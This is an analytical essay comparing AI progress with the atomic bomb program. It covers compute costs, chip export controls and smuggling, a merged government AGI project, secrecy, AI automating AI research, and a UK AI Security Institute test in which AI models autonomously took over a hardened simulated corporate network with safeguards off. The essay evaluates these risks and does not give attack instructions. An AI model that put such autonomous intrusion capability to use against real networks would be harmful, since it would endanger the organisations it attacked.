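Because chips get cheaper, spending grows more slowly than computing power. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, spending grows about 1.9-fold a year and takes seven years to grow a hundredfold. Spending on the American bomb program grew more than a hundredfold when the work moved from laboratories to factories, and most of that increase came within two years.

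For sudden progress, the most important difference between the bomb and AI is that AI is useful before it is finished. Half a critical mass of uranium was worthless as a weapon, but OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, all using systems short of AGI. As Christiano argued, developers therefore have little reason to skip the intermediate steps. AI investors can also try one model before paying for the next, whereas Roosevelt had to fund the bomb based only on a calculation.

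None of this rules out a sudden jump in AI abilities later. Physicists knew about the gap between chemical and nuclear energy before they built a bomb, because they had measured the energy of single fissions. AI researchers have no comparable measurements showing a large gap between abilities that AI has yet to reach. The case for a coming jump rests on arguments about how AI might change its own development.

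### Chips compared with ore

People who want to slow China's AI work often compare chips to uranium. Both are physical, expensive and traceable, and the United States and its allies began with most of the supply of both.

Advanced chips are a better point of control than uranium ore. Groves could not keep uranium from Stalin, who had enough labor to mine poorer ore, but labor alone cannot produce advanced chips. They come from a few extremely complex factories, which makes them more like enriched uranium than ore, and enrichment was the step that stopped wartime programs.

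Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI (November 2026) in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only these two sites and leaves out all other computing capacity that Chinese companies own or rent.

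At the rate chip sales have been growing, closing a fourteenfold gap in computing hardware would take almost three years, even if the leader added none. Yet Chinese models trail by months. Ideas evidently spread much faster than hardware, through published research, departing employees and the study of competitors' products. Ideas also reached the Soviet bomb program much faster than hardware did.

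A shortage of material also limits an AI project less than it would a bomb project. Too little uranium-235 produces no explosion at all, while a developer with too few chips can still build a somewhat weaker model or serve fewer customers. Export controls can therefore keep a rival behind while they last, but they cannot keep it out of the field entirely, as a lack of fissile material would have done.

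The chip controls also have gaps. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that month that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of DeepSeek's models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026). Groves expected the Soviet Union to need far longer than it did to build a bomb, and chip policymakers could make the same mistake.

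### What could bring back the conditions of 1942

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a government that merges the leading developers and takes control of all AGI development, possibly by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private companies. The merged project would have four or five times the computing power of today's largest developer. Berg and Ho estimate that the extra computing power is worth about one year of progress. The merger would remove the domestic competitors that now build the intermediate versions, but Chinese companies would continue to build theirs.

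Secrecy could make progress look sudden without changing its speed. Leading companies already keep their strongest models to themselves. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) covers OpenAI's claim that an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. If a company released only every third version, the public would see improvements about three times as large, a third as often. Rivals who compared their work with public models would also underestimate how far behind they were, much as German physicists did until Hiroshima.

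Complete silence would be hard to keep. If a large AI company stopped selling new models, its investors would ask why, and outsiders could suspect a secret project, as Flerov did when he noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing.

The most serious possibility is that AI speeds up AI research. A developer slightly ahead could then use its better model to pull further ahead, and a crowded field could turn into a field of one without any merger. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The company used ratings from its own models, and people supervised the work. If the AI's share cost no human time and the rest went on as before, the research would go at most about a third faster:

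1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

At 90 percent, the same formula gives a tenfold increase, so a steady rise in the AI's share could have a small effect for some time and then a large one.

The formula leaves out the wait for chips and experiments, which faster thinking does not remove, and assumes that all research is equally easy to hand over to AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) tested a harder part of the job by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. In late 2026, AI was speeding up the routine work but had not replaced the people with new ideas, who were also the hardest group for the Manhattan Project to expand.

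If rivals can copy a new method within months, faster research at one company soon becomes faster research at all of them. A runaway lead would also have to grow by more than a few months' worth of progress before rivals caught on. Secrecy makes this more likely by delaying copying, so secrecy and a runaway lead are more dangerous together than either is alone.

### A sudden result among competitors

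A recent cybersecurity result bears on whether abrupt gains can happen in a crowded field. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes tests of whether AI models can break into simulated company networks built by the institute. The hardest network had strong defenses and no deliberately planted weakness. OpenAI's two newest models took it over without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

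The conditions favored the attacker because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, one company's successive models went from a score of zero to a full score, and at least two competitors were close behind. No government had merged any AI developers, and the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

A score can jump without a jump in ability behind it. Breaking into a network takes many steps, and the test counts only complete success. Suppose an attack needs 30 steps and the model must get every one right:

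| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A model whose success rate per step rises steadily from 90 to 99 percent goes from near-certain failure to probable success on the whole task. Errors per step fall tenfold, but this can happen in many small stages that do not show up in the final score. These numbers are illustrative, and a real attacker can often retry a failed step.

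The institute's earlier results suggest stages of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network, and within eight months a different company's model beat the hardened one. Progress was very fast and shared among competitors. To tell whether ability itself jumped between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, researchers would need to know how far into the network the older model got before it failed. A threshold explains the result if that model usually stopped a step or two short, but something larger changed if it never got past the first defenses.

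The atomic bomb differs from both cases because the underlying quantity, energy released per kilogram, jumped about 2,500-fold regardless of the target it was measured against. This distinction may not matter to a company whose network has just become vulnerable, since it has the same few months to fix its defenses either way, but it matters to a government that hopes for warning. Measuring the separate steps can reveal steady improvement beneath a pass-or-fail score, but in 1945 there were no smaller atomic explosions to measure.
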